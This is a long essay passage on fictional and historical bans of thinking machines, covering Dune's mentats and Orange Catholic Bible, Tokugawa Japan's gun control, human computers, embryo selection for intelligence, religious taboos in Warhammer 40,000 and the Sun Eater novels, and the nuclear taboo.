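But the risk that someone will break a ban can also rise over time. People forget why they were afraid, as the colonies did in *Battlestar Galactica* after forty years of peace. Permitted technology keeps improving, so a project that once needed a whole planet's industry may eventually need only a workshop. The reward for cheating may grow too. A war can make every government desperate in the same year, so a long quiet period is less reassuring than the formula suggests.

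A thousand worlds are also not fully independent, because they copy one another's machines, so a machine built on one world can quickly spread to many. A single strong authority over all of them could reduce the risk on each world, but the ban would then depend on that authority. One well-placed Zhat Vash agent was enough to impose a ban on the whole Federation, which later lifted it with a single decision. A ban can also be repealed without anyone having violated it. Even a 1% yearly chance of repeal would end nearly every ban within a thousand years, however well it was policed.

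### Japan's retreat from firearms

Few countries have given up a powerful technology they already had. The best-known example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. Portuguese traders had brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths soon made their own in large numbers, and guns helped decide the wars that united the country.

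In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American essayist Noel Perrin wrote that the Japanese had more guns than any European country in the late sixteenth century, and then deliberately went back to the sword. Without announcing a ban, the Tokugawa government brought the gunsmiths under central control from 1607, required its permission for every order and approved very few. It paid the smiths a salary even when they had nothing to make, which kept them from working for anyone else. Output eventually fell to a few hundred guns a year at most. Perrin thought this was possible because Japan was hard to invade, and because the samurai, its large warrior class, valued swords as symbols of honour and disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. He wanted readers to conclude that people can choose to give up a technology, and he had nuclear weapons in mind.

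Historians of Japan have disputed much of this. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), shows that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to drive wild boar and other animals off their crops. Officials registered these guns and treated them largely as farm tools. Fujiki Hisashi, in a 2005 book on the campaigns to confiscate commoners' weapons, known as sword hunts, argues that villages kept far more weapons than the official story suggests. He thinks people stopped using them on one another. Farmers who protested against their lords generally left their guns at home. The shogunate and the regional lords also kept their own arsenals, and schools of gunnery continued to teach.

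The critics seem to be right about how many guns there were. Japan had little war, and that alone would have reduced orders for new military guns. But peace doesn't explain why the government wanted to control every gunsmith, and Perrin was right that it succeeded in limiting who could make guns. His case is best understood as a licensing system in a peaceful country whose rulers were well supplied with guns. It resembles the Mercatoria's arrangement more than a commandment that applies to everyone.

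Even on Perrin's version, Japan's retreat lasted only about 250 years. A ban with an even chance of lasting that long has a yearly risk of about 0.28%, forty times that of a ban with an even chance of lasting ten thousand years. To match the Jihad, Japan would have had to repeat its success forty times in a row, and the odds against that are about a trillion to one. One country's history can't establish a yearly risk, though, and Japan might have gone on much longer if foreigners had left it alone.

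By the 1840s Takashima Shūhan, a samurai from Nagasaki, had imported Dutch flintlocks and was urging the shogunate to modernise its army. In 1853 an American squadron under Matthew Perry sailed into the bay below the capital with guns that the coastal defences could not match. The shogunate and its rivals hurried to buy foreign rifles, and in 1868 they used them against each other in the civil war that ended Tokugawa rule.

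## Trained and altered humans in place of computers

Tokugawa Japan could manage with few new guns because it had little war. But a society that gives up computers still has to keep accounts, steer ships and plan campaigns. In *Dune*, specialists who have trained for years do this work.

### Mentats, navigators and the Bene Gesserit

A mentat memorises large amounts of information and uses it to calculate, estimate probabilities and give advice. When Baron Harkonnen orders Piter de Vries to "function as a Mentat", Piter straightens his body, enters a kind of trance and works out what Paul's family will probably do next. Paul's father employs an older mentat, Thufir Hawat, to help him manage money and outmanoeuvre his enemies.

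The Spacing Guild's navigators take enormous doses of melange, a drug that gives them a limited ability to see the future. They can see which routes between the stars end in disaster and choose a safe one, which spares them much of the calculation.

The Bene Gesserit learn to control every muscle and nerve. When a sandslide buries Paul's mother, Jessica, she slows her body down until she needs very little air. Members of the order can choose the sex of a child, hear whether a speaker is lying, and use a tone of voice that makes people obey before they think. Kennedy (2020), in *The Softer Side of Dune*, sees these skills as filling gaps that technology has left. This interpretation works well for Reverend Mothers' inherited memories, which serve as an archive, but it is less convincing for lie detection, because a device that only records someone's pulse doesn't think, and the commandment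 gives no obvious reason to forbid it.

Kennedy argues that Herbert made these people believable by extending ideas from psychology that many of his readers already half knew. In the 1950s, psychologists were becoming interested in how the mind stores and processes information, partly because computers had given them a new way to think about it. Mentats, who replaced the computers that people had destroyed, therefore owe something to a theory that computers inspired. Herbert also had a model in his grandmother Mary, who had little education but a remarkable memory and a gift for figures.

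The psychologists Ralph and Irene Slattery, friends of Herbert's, encouraged his interest in Freud and Jung. Kennedy traces the Reverend Mothers' memories to Jung's collective unconscious, a store of memories and instincts that all people supposedly share. She connects the commanding voice with general semantics, a training method from the 1930s that tried to free people from the hidden assumptions in their language. The order's control of the body resembles yoga and biofeedback, in which people learn to influence functions such as heart rate. The navigators reflect the hope, common in the 1960s, that drugs would give people new mental powers.

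These sources explain why readers accept the abilities, but some are much stronger evidence than others that anyone could have them. People can learn some control over their heart rate, but nobody has found a way for a woman to inherit her great-grandmother's memories. *Dune Genetics*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, compares this part of the series to occult beliefs about a cosmic record of all events.

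### What the substitutes cost

The navigators cannot live normally without melange. Edric, the first one Herbert describes at length, floats in a tank of orange gas and looks like a fish with human features. The addiction also makes the empire fragile, because melange comes from a single planet and only the Guild can carry people between the stars. At the end of *Dune*, Paul threatens to destroy the supply, and the Guild forces the emperor to give up his throne. A monopoly like this tends to slow change, but it also lets one person overthrow a government by threatening the supply.

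Members of the Bene Gesserit give up control over their own families. The order tells Jessica to have a daughter, whom it plans to marry to a Harkonnen heir, but she disobeys and has Paul because the duke wants a son. Yet the order sees itself as defending human dignity. In *Dune Messiah*, Paul offers it a child of his by artificial insemination, and Mohiam is filled with loathing. In a passage that *Dune notes* quotes, she reflects that nobody may even imply "that men might be bred on the level of animals". Her order has been arranging births for many generations, so she seems to object to the artificial method rather than to planned breeding.

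Mentats seem to lose status because they do the work that computers once did. The Baron introduces Piter to his nephew with the words "It has been trained and conditioned to perform certain duties", and after Piter dies, he plans to send to Tleilax for a new mentat. Even Jessica tells Hawat that applying logic to everything is unnatural, and that people put up with it because it is useful. When Mohiam asks Paul whether he has "studied the Mentat in your service", Paul answers that he has studied *with* Hawat, which is a more polite way to talk about a teacher. *Dune Messiah* explains that the old distrust of computers "colored the human computer as well".

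Like the machines they replaced, Mentats can reason well and still reach a false conclusion if their information is false. Hawat becomes convinced that Jessica has betrayed the family, partly because the Harkonnens have planted evidence against her, and he believes it almost to the end of the novel.

### Enslaved specialists in *A Deepness in the Sky*

In Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky*, nobody has banned AI, but it doesn't work, so a civilisation called the Emergents uses people instead. The Emergents infect them with a brain virus and adjust it with a device like a medical scanner until each victim cares only about one speciality, such as translation or programming. They call this condition Focus. Focused people can barely feed themselves, and reversing the process is dangerous. Walton (2011) calls them "unquestionably slaves" in *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*.

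A young trader, Ezr Vinh, tells his Focused girlfriend Trixia that she is a human being and not a machine. After several seconds she looks up in surprise and asks, "Really? I'm not a machine?" A reader's comment below Walton's review explains that the delay occurs because Trixia is relaying a question from one of the planet's spider-like natives, who has been using her as a translator. He thought she was a device, since he had no way to tell a slave from a computer over the connection.

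*LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* (2026) compares the Focused to today's language models, which also translate, write programs and sometimes make things up. It notes that the Emergents usually let a person become an expert before Focusing them. The comparison fits the work the Focused do, but unlike a language model, a Focused expert has lost a family and a life of their own.

The traders' secret leader, Pham Nuwen, is tempted to adopt Focus because it would let him hold an empire together. The computer scientist Alex Groce writes that the failure of AI and of better software pushes Pham to consider "monstrous means". Pham eventually rejects Focus as too harmful. Walton recalls that many people in online discussions said they would use it if it were voluntary and reversible, but she answers that employers would soon hire only people who "volunteered". A similar point about competition appears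 in the Erewhonian treatise on machines, and it seems right here too.

The Emergents want obedient specialists because they lack thinking machines, and they would want them just as much if the machines were banned. A ban could therefore encourage the same abuse, as it does with the servitors of *Warhammer 40,000*. But slavery isn't inevitable without thinking machines, since the traders have no AI either and have built a rich civilisation with free people and ordinary computers.

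### How many people equal one computer?

Until the 1940s, "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations for a living, so history gives some idea of what human computers can do. In the 1760s Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, hired people to work at home on the tables that sailors used to find their longitude. Two people did each calculation separately and a third compared the results. Maskelyne dismissed two computers for copying from each other.

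In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised a large office to produce new mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned these into simple steps, and a third group of sixty or more people only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage, who later designed mechanical computers, reported that nine-tenths of the third group knew no other arithmetic, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. The Mathematical Tables Project in New York began in 1938, divided the work in a similar way, and employed about 450 people at its height.

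The best mental calculators are far faster than these clerks were. Aaryan Shukla, a boy from India who practises five or six hours a day, set six records in one day in Dubai, according to Guinness World Records' *‘Human Calculator Kid’ shatters six world records with incredibly speedy mental maths* (2025). For one of them, he multiplied ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds. La Nación's *Tiene 16 años, puede sumar 50 números de cinco cifras* (2026) reports that by November 2026 he was sixteen and held nine Guinness records. A forum post, *Aaryan Shukla created two new World Records*, reports that in April 2026 he divided ten ten-digit numbers by five-digit ones in 28.81 seconds.

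Adding long numbers is a standard event at the Mental Calculation World Cup. *Mental Calculation World Cup Results 2018* (World Mental Calculation, 2018) lists Jeonghee Lee of South Korea as that year's winner, with 33 sums of ten ten-digit numbers in seven minutes and a score of 30 after deductions. The highest score in the all-time rankings, *League Statistics*, is 33, by Yuki Kimura of Japan in 2016.

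The table compares these performances with those of the IBM 7090, a large computer that NASA used for its first crewed flights in the early 1960s. IBM said the 7090 could do 229,000 additions, 39,500 multiplications or 32,700 divisions per second. A sum of ten numbers counts as nine additions.

| Task | Human performance | Time per operation | People needed to match one IBM 7090 |
|---|---|---|---|
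| Adding four-digit numbers | Shukla: 100 numbers in 30.9 seconds | 0.31 seconds | 71,000 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | Lee: 33 sums of ten in 7 minutes | 1.4 seconds | 324,000 |
| Dividing a ten-digit number by a five-digit one | Shukla: ten in 28.81 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 94,000 |
| Multiplying two five-digit numbers | Shukla: ten in 51.69 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 204,000 |
| Multiplying two eight-digit numbers | Shukla: ten in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds | 15.5 seconds | 614,000 |

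These figures overstate what humans could do, because nobody keeps up a record pace all day. The machine could also run day and night, so replacing it would take three shifts of people. If a second person repeats every calculation to catch mistakes, as in Maskelyne's system, matching the machine at eight-digit multiplication would take about 3.7 million people as fast as Shukla, and the Mental Calculation World Cup attracts only a few dozen competitors.

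The estimate is similar for ordinary office workers with desk calculators. Martin Weik's *The ENIAC Story* (1961), a history of an early American electronic computer, says that a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out the path of a shell. ENIAC took 30 seconds, so matching its speed would take 2,400 such people. The IBM 7090 added about 46 times as fast as ENIAC and multiplied about 110 times as fast, so matching it would take roughly 110,000 to 265,000 people, or at least 240 offices the size of the Mathematical Tables Project.

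A society without computers wouldn't need to replace all of their capacity. People do an enormous number of calculations only because computers have made them almost free. De Prony's tables let everyone look up results that had been calculated once. A government that had to pay a clerk for every multiplication would choose its problems carefully and accept rougher answers.

Some calculations are hard to reduce to a size that a few people can handle. In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson estimated that 64,000 human computers could calculate the world's weather only just as fast as it happened. He imagined them in a vast round hall, with a man on a central pillar shining coloured lights at any section that ran ahead or fell behind. An empire in *Dune* could presumably afford such a hall, but it would probably choose to go without the forecasts.

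### Arithmetic and judgement

Dukes and barons hire mentats mainly for advice on whom to trust and what an enemy will do, not for arithmetic, and in the 1960s people were far better at giving such advice than any computer. Chess gives a rough measure of the gap, although it is much simpler than politics. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack played in human tournaments at the level of a modest club player. In 1968 the Scottish master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. Good players could still beat the best computers at chess, even though a single computer could do arithmetic faster than hundreds of thousands of people.

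Arithmetic is also much easier than advice to divide among many people. A hundred clerks can do a hundred multiplications in the time one clerk takes to do one, but a hundred average advisers together don't give advice as good as a brilliant adviser's. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played an online game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won, although his opponents played unusually well.

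People and computers worked well together at first. Before John Glenn orbited the Earth in 1962, he asked for Katherine Johnson, a NASA mathematician, to check the flight figures that an IBM 7090 had produced. She worked for about a day and a half with a desk calculator and got the same results. The machine was much faster, but Glenn trusted her more, and she could tell whether an answer made sense.

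A ruler who banned computers in 1965 would therefore have lost a lot of help with arithmetic but almost no advice. A ban in 2026 would take away much more, because AI can now read reports, weigh evidence and draft plans for millions of people at once. A mentat might still be better at judging a rival he has known for thirty years, but an argument for mentats that relies on the computers of Herbert's day is badly out of date.

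### Could anyone train a mentat?

Branwen thinks mentats are impossible without breeding on a massive scale. He says educators have tried and failed for centuries to turn ordinary children into prodigies, and that memory exercises and stimulants give small benefits at best. He adds that people breeding humans for a mentat's level of intelligence would set off a technological explosion before they reached it.

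The best-known experiment on trained memory partly supports him. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student with an ordinary memory who practised repeating strings of digits for about 230 hours. He went from recalling 7 digits to recalling 79, mostly by treating groups of digits as running times, which he knew well. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could remember only about six, so the training had improved his memory for digits but not his memory in general.

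Shukla's case is harder to interpret. He began training at six, won medals abroad at eight and practises for hours every day, so training clearly matters. But his father calls him "a one in a billion kind of person" and says nobody else in the family calculates like this. A school that trained a thousand ordinary children as hard would probably produce some excellent calculators, but perhaps none as good as Shukla.

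Still, people keep finding better techniques. According to *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records*, the record for remembering digits spoken at one per second rose from 128 in 2001 to 456 in 2015, much too quickly for genetic change to explain. Schools that competed for ten thousand years to train the best minds could discover a great deal, so Branwen is probably too confident about the limits of training. His argument about general intelligence is stronger, because the techniques that break records rarely help with anything else, and a mentat has to be good at nearly everything.

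Breeding could in principle do more. Geneticists estimate the gain in one generation by multiplying a trait's heritability by how far the chosen parents exceed the average. About two-thirds of people score within 15 points of the average IQ of 100. If IQ is 50% heritable and all parents score 15 points above average, their children will average about 7.5 points above it. Ten generations of this would in theory add 75 points in about 250 years. The estimate is crude, but such gains can continue for a long time. Researchers in Illinois have raised the oil content of maize by selective breeding for more than a hundred generations.

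The Bene Gesserit have had thousands of years for their breeding plan, but such a plan would also require people to control who has children with whom for centuries and to keep their successors loyal to it. A ban on computers might delay Branwen's technological explosion by keeping clever people away from them, but those people would also be the most capable of getting round the ban.

### Making people smarter before building AI

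Some people who want to ban superintelligence hope for something like mentats. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, call for an international ban because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. They suggest using the time to make people smarter with biotechnology, in the hope that smarter humans could eventually work out how to build the machines safely. Their ban is closer to a long pause than to the commandment in *Dune*, where Mohiam values trained humans because the machines are gone for good.

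Yudkowsky and Soares think that today's researchers are not able to solve alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. A researcher who can invent a plan may not be able to see why it will fail, and with superintelligence there may be no second try. Much smarter people might recognise a bad plan before anyone relied on it. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider improving a human mind safer than building a new kind of mind, since an enhanced person still starts with human feelings and loyalties. That seems reasonable for modest changes but less certain for large ones, because nobody knows how else a person with a very different brain would change.

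The available methods are far weaker than the plan requires. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can already pay a company to score their embryos' genes, then choose which embryo to implant. In 2025 two American companies, Nucleus and Herasight, offered predictions of intelligence, at prices from about $6,000 to $50,000. But *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), by Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues, estimated that a child from the top-scoring embryo would score only about 2.5 IQ points higher than one from an average embryo.

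Better genetic scores would help, though not enormously. If a score explained a tenth of the variation in IQ between people, its predictions for one couple's embryos would typically spread about 3.4 points either side of their average, since scores vary less between siblings than between strangers. The best of ten embryos would usually be about one and a half times that far above average, a gain of roughly five points. Many parents might want that gain, but it won't produce a scientist who can solve a problem that no one else alive can solve.

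Gene editing could go further if it worked for intelligence. In May 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with an editing therapy designed for him alone, which corrected a single faulty gene in his liver. Intelligence, however, depends on thousands of genes with tiny effects, and an adult's brain is much harder to reach than a liver. In a 2023 article, GeneSmith, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, proposed making hundreds of edits in adult brains. By early 2025, in *How to Make Superbabies*, he was mainly recommending changes before birth. Brain implants are no closer to raising intelligence. Neuralink, the best-known company developing them, had about a dozen users in September 2025, and its devices let paralysed people control computers but did not make anyone cleverer.

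Enhancement will be slow if it has to happen before birth. A child born in 2028 would probably not be doing important research until the early 2050s. Without a ban, AI would have changed beyond recognition by then, so the plan depends on a ban lasting that long. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 78% chance of lasting 25 years, but at 5% a year the chance is only 28%. A method that worked on adults would therefore be very valuable, and the lack of one is a serious problem for the proposal.

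Enhancement could also worsen inequality. If it costs $50,000 on top of fertility treatment, mostly rich families will buy it at first. Genetic scores also tend to be less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the research has been on Europeans. Mohiam complained that people with machines had enslaved people without them, and people with better genes could do something similar. Supporters reply that prices fall and that governments could pay, as they do for vaccines. They could, but the plan calls for a few extraordinary people as soon as possible, not a small benefit for everyone.

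Critics also see a return to eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws inspired by it. Supporters of embryo selection answer that parents would choose for themselves and nobody would stop anyone from having children. That difference is important, but the choice can become less free over time. If most children at a good school had enhanced genes, other parents would feel they had to follow, much as Walton expects workers to "volunteer" for Focus. The children have no say, and those born for the sake of AI research might resent it. Jessica agreed to join the Bene Gesserit's plan and then changed her mind. A new generation of geniuses could do the same, and some might decide to build the forbidden machine.

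## Bans held in place by religion

A permanent ban on thinking machines has to bind people who never saw what the machines did. A law works while people remember the reasons for it or fear the penalties, but the memory and the fear can both fade. The colonies in *Battlestar Galactica* dropped their network rule after a few quiet decades. Many writers therefore make the ban a taboo, which people obey without weighing the consequences because breaking it would feel like defilement or sacrilege. Most people, for example, would refuse to eat human flesh even if a doctor guaranteed it was safe, whether or not they knew how the taboo began.

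A taboo also makes enforcement easier, because the owner of a secret machine feels guilt or disgust whether or not anyone finds it. If S is the weight of that feeling, cheating is worthwhile only when (1 − q)G is greater than qL + S, where G is the gain, q the chance that the authorities find the machine and L the owner's loss if they do. Without the taboo, authorities who catch one cheat in ten need a penalty of nine times the gain. If S is half of G, a little over four times is enough. If S is above 0.9G, they need no penalty at all. This calculation assumes that owners weigh their disgust against the gain, though, and someone with a full-strength taboo never considers cheating.

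People who obey a religious ban without knowing the reasons for it can't easily tell when those reasons have changed, or which machines it was meant to cover.

### The Orange Catholic Bible

The commandment in *Dune* sounds ancient because Herbert borrowed its language from the King James Bible, where the commandment against idols forbids "any likeness of any thing" and God makes man "in our image, after our likeness". On this reading, anyone who builds a mind is taking over God's work. A believer can accept this objection without knowing any history, unlike Mohiam's objection that people with machines enslaved others.

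An appendix to the novel explains where the Orange Catholic Bible came from. After the Jihad, leaders of religions whose followers had killed billions began to meet, encouraged by the Spacing Guild and the Bene Gesserit. They found that all their faiths shared one commandment, "Thou shall not disfigure the soul", and set up a Commission of Ecumenical Translators to produce a common scripture. Its 121 delegates worked for seven years, while riots over the project killed perhaps eighty million people. After the book appeared, mobs lynched eighteen delegates within two months, and fifty-three others recanted within a year. Critics blamed "the hubris of reason". The chairman, Toure Bomoko, seemed to admit that the commission should never have created new symbols, and had to flee into exile.

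Ninety generations later, the book is everywhere, and Paul routinely recites from it. Evidently a religious text can become accepted despite a poor reception if it survives long enough. Bomoko warned that "symbols endure when their meaning is lost". A taboo is both attractive and dangerous because it can last after people forget the reason for it.

According to the appendix, the empire's ruling class and the Guild regard religion as a puppet show that keeps the public docile, and the Bene Gesserit privately deny that they are a religious order. They mostly obey the commandment anyway. The Guild and the Bene Gesserit benefit from it, but self-interest doesn't explain why the Baron obeys, since he finds his mentat exasperating and could make good use of a computer. He presumably fears people who do believe. A noble house caught with a thinking machine would give its rivals an excuse to attack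 and its own soldiers a reason to desert. So a taboo can restrain unbelievers as long as they think most other people hold it. It restrains them much less in private, which helps explain why Ix has so many customers.

### Jihad, crusade and Islam

Herbert took much of the religion in *Dune* from Islam, including the word "jihad", which means struggle and can refer to a war or to a person's struggle against their own faults. Syed Mustafa Ali's *A Butlerian Hauntology* (2025) argues that Herbert conflates jihad with crusade. Ali traces the Butlerian Jihad to the machine treatise in *Erewhon* and looks at the ideas about class and race that come with it. He still wants to keep the idea of such a revolt. He regards AI as a colonising force used against "the wretched of the earth", and ends by asking what it would mean to call for a Butlerian Jihad today.

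Ali's charge seems fair for this jihad. Herbert's glossary defines it as a crusade. The revolt has an English surname and produces a Bible with a commandment in the style of the King James Version, so hardly anything about it is Islamic except the word. Leto later explains that people were fighting a "machine-attitude" as much as machines, which comes closer to the wider meaning of jihad because it makes part of the struggle a struggle with themselves.

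Ali Karjoo-Ravary, who has studied Herbert's papers, defends Herbert in Al Jazeera's *In Dune, Paul Atreides led a jihad, not a crusade*, written in 2020 after a trailer for the new film replaced "jihad" with "crusade". He counts only three uses of "crusade" in the six novels, and says that Herbert treated crusade as a kind of jihad, while many of his readers treated jihad as a kind of crusade. He thinks Herbert had in mind the wars that Sufis, Muslim mystics, led against the French, Russian and British empires. In those wars, a leader's spiritual transformation made the fighting legitimate. Paul fits this pattern very well, since he drinks a dangerous drug, gains new powers and leads a desert people against an empire. But the six novels describe no such leader for the Butlerian Jihad, so the pattern fits it poorly.

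In *The Muslimness of Dune* (2021), Haris Durrani accepts that the novels are orientalist, meaning that they repeat Western images of Muslim societies as exotic, but he also finds them "thoroughly Muslim". He relates Bomoko's regret to a Muslim debate about *taqlid*, the unthinking imitation of earlier authorities, and *ijtihad*, independent reasoning. Durrani thinks Bomoko saw how *ijtihad* can become *taqlid*, although people usually treat the two as opposites. Scholars work out a system by reason, and everyone else then follows it by rote. That is a good description of what happens to the commandment. Mahabir is less forgiving in *Frank Herbert’s ‘Dune’ and Orientalism* (2022), calling the novel "inarguably rife with orientalist motifs and imagery" and saying that it is "far too easy" to criticise on these grounds. She and Durrani could both be right, since a writer can study a religion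 closely and still romanticise the people who practise it.

In *The Engineered Messiah*, Aldemir and Ataseven (2026) focus more on how the empire uses religion. They compare it to an operating system for controlling people. Their best evidence is the Missionaria Protectiva, the branch of the Bene Gesserit that plants what Herbert's glossary calls "infectious superstitions" on remote planets. When Paul and his mother, Jessica, flee into the desert, the native Fremen are expecting a saviour, the Mahdi, whose mother will be a Bene Gesserit. Jessica recognises her own order's phrases in their prophecies and plays the role they give her. The legend saves her life, but it also gives Paul an army of believers whom he cannot stop from waging a holy war across the empire.

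Aldemir and Ataseven also argue that the Butlerian Jihad never freed anyone from machines, because it moved the computing into human bodies and institutions: "The cage changes materials, but the cage still exists." This goes too far. If every institution with fixed procedures counts as a machine, no society could ever have given machines up. A mentat, unlike a machine, can also resign, lie or change sides. But their account of the Missionaria reveals a weakness in any ban that rests on faith, because whoever controls the faith can reinterpret the ban. Leto's subjects worship him as a god, so none of them can object when he buys machines from Ix.

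### Holy machines in *Warhammer 40,000*

In *Warhammer 40,000*, the Adeptus Mechanicus, a priesthood based on Mars, condemns thinking machines but worships technology. It builds and repairs most of the machinery in humanity's empire, the Imperium. Its members believe in a Machine God, replace much of their own bodies with metal, and work on broken engines with incense and prayer as well as tools.

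In *Warhammer 40,000*, priests call any sentient machine an "Abominable Intelligence", according to the article of that name in the fan encyclopedia Lexicanum. Such machines rebelled in the distant past and fought bloody wars against their makers. The Emperor then personally forbade anyone to build or service a machine that can think and act independently. By the time the game takes place, he has been barely alive on a golden throne for ten thousand years, so nobody can ask him to change the ban. Most of his subjects worship him, so suggesting that he was wrong would be heresy.

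The priests do allow "machine spirits", which they believe live in every complex machine and need soothing. This seems to be pure superstition for a lamp or a rifle, but the spirit in a Land Raider, a heavy tank, can drive and shoot. In one well-known story, a Land Raider called Rynn's Might fights on against alien invaders without its crew. Lexicanum says that a machine spirit differs from an AI in having "no ability to enhance itself". This is a sensible distinction, close to the one the police in *Neuromancer* use. But the priests seem to go by tradition more than by any test of self-improvement, so they revere an ancient tank that fights alone as a holy relic but might condemn a new one as an abomination for doing the same.

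The Mechanicus may even revere some of the things it is supposed to destroy. It values no relic more than a Standard Template Construct, an ancient system that holds designs for lost technology, and Lexicanum lists that system among AIs.

A government with an ordinary law can license a useful exception, as the Council does in *Mass Effect*. This is harder with a religious taboo, because a licence to commit sacrilege makes little sense. It is easier to decide that the taboo never covered the useful thing. Catholics in Venezuela eat capybara, a large rodent, during Lent because church authorities long ago classed it with fish. The Mechanicus uses the term "machine spirit" in the same way, and the flaw in both cases is that a new name doesn't change what the thing is.

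Where other societies would use robots, the Mechanicus uses servitors. The priests take a criminal, or a body they have grown in a vat, remove most of the mind and fit tools or weapons in place of limbs. A servitor can load a gun or scrub a deck but has very little initiative. In some editions of the game's rules, it may stand still if no supervisor is nearby. Servitors don't break the Emperor's decree, since their brains are human and they barely think. A servitor is arguably safer than a robot, because a damaged brain can't copy or improve itself, but making one is morally far worse. The taboo has led the priests to feel horror at machines that resemble people, but not at people they have turned into machines.

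In *Warhammer 40,000*, the taboo protects even people who couldn't understand the argument for it. Daemons are real in this setting, and according to Lexicanum, they corrupt AIs especially easily because an AI sees a daemon only as a source of power to exploit and never notices the effect on its own mind. A priest who has forgotten the old science but refuses to touch a thinking machine is therefore safer than a skilled engineer who thinks the ban is out of date.

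Religion can also lead a society to keep its thinking machines. The Leagues of Votann, a people descended from human miners, revere their oldest AIs as ancestors and live alongside intelligent robots called Ironkin.

### The Chantry in the Sun Eater novels

In Christopher Ruocchio's Sun Eater novels, which begin with *Empire of Silence* (2018), the church polices the ban on thinking machines. The Sollan Empire dates from a victory over the Mericanii, a people ruled by their own machines. Its state religion, the Holy Terran Chantry, worships Earth, humanity's lost home, and honours the emperor who won that war as a god. The Chantry calls thinking machines "daimons". Its inquisitors can torture people they suspect of dealing with forbidden machines, and even great lords fear them.

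The narrator, Hadrian Marlowe, is a lord's son whose father wants him to become a Chantry priest. Hadrian has no faith and the Chantry's cruelty disgusts him, but his father doesn't mind, since he mainly wants the family to have an ally inside a powerful institution. Hadrian would prefer to be a scholiast, one of the scholars who train their memory and suppress their emotions to do much of what computers once did. He runs away rather than join the Chantry. A church that recruits like this will soon have many officers who enforce the taboo without feeling it and are therefore more willing to bend it.

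Hadrian later falls in love with Valka Onderra, a foreign scholar with a computer implanted in her brain. Such implants are normal in her country, but in the empire the Chantry could kill her for having one. The implant makes her a better scholar and shows no sign of trying to rule anyone. An official who remembered what the Mericanii machines did could tell that she doesn't pose the same danger, but an inquisitor looking for defilement has no reason to consider the difference.

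The Chantry keeps some forbidden knowledge for itself, which gives it much of its power over the nobility. Dangerous machines also survive elsewhere. In *Howling Dark* (2019), Hadrian travels beyond the empire to Vorgossos, whose ancient ruler keeps a surviving Mericanii intelligence made largely of human tissue. In *Demon in White* (2020), he finds another in a restricted archive of the empire's own great library. There may be good reasons to preserve such things, since inspectors need to know what to look for. But subjects who ask what the Chantry has locked away risk being accused of heresy, so they cannot safely find out whether it is studying the machines or using them.

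Other fictional churches are equally inconsistent. In the *Halo* games, the Covenant, an alliance of alien species, considers AI sinful. But it also worships a vanished civilisation, the Forerunners, and its leaders call one of the Forerunners' robotic caretakers an oracle, although it is obviously an AI. In Dan Simmons's *Endymion* (1996), the Catholic Church promises its members physical resurrection through a cross-shaped parasite that works only with the help of the AIs the Church condemns.

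### Do taboos last? The case of nuclear weapons

These stories assume that a taboo can hold for thousands of years. Nobody has tried one on thinking machines, but political scientists have argued for decades over whether a taboo has prevented nuclear war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which would have surprised many American leaders of the 1950s. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the highest-ranking American military officer, predicted that using nuclear weapons would become accepted throughout the world.

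Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that a taboo developed against using nuclear weapons first. She means a shared belief that first use is wrong, not just the fact that nobody has done it. The belief involves dread of what would follow, and it draws a sharp line between nuclear weapons and all others, however small the bomb. She admits that the taboo is unusual, because the nuclear powers own thousands of warheads and plan how to use them, whereas Hindus who avoid beef don't keep a supply ready and practise cooking it.

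Sceptics reply that leaders were only being prudent, since a nuclear attack might bring one in return. Tannenwald answers that the inhibition has also worked where deterrence did not, and that it grew partly because protest movements, the United Nations and countries without the bomb pushed for it, while American governments resisted because they wanted to keep the option of using nuclear weapons. If she is right, campaigners can create something like a taboo within a generation, even when the most powerful country in the world objects, which would be encouraging for anyone who wanted one on superintelligence.

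If people hold a real taboo, changing the pros and cons shouldn't easily change their minds, according to Washington Monthly's *Americans Don’t Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011). *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this by giving a sample of Americans a news story about terrorists building a nuclear bomb in a Syrian laboratory, which the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. When both had a 90% chance of success, only about a fifth of people preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about half did. Those who opposed using nuclear weapons seemed to be weighing consequences too, since they worried mainly about setting a precedent that other countries might follow.

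*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated President Truman's choice of 1945. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, three nationally representative groups read mock news articles about a war with Iran. The United States could continue a ground invasion, losing about 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 67% preferred a conventional bombing that killed 100,000 civilians. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, this fell to 55.6% for a nuclear strike with the same death toll, and to 47.7% for one that killed two million. In each nuclear scenario, just over 59% would have supported a president who ordered the strike. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the support for killing two million people was the study's most shocking finding.

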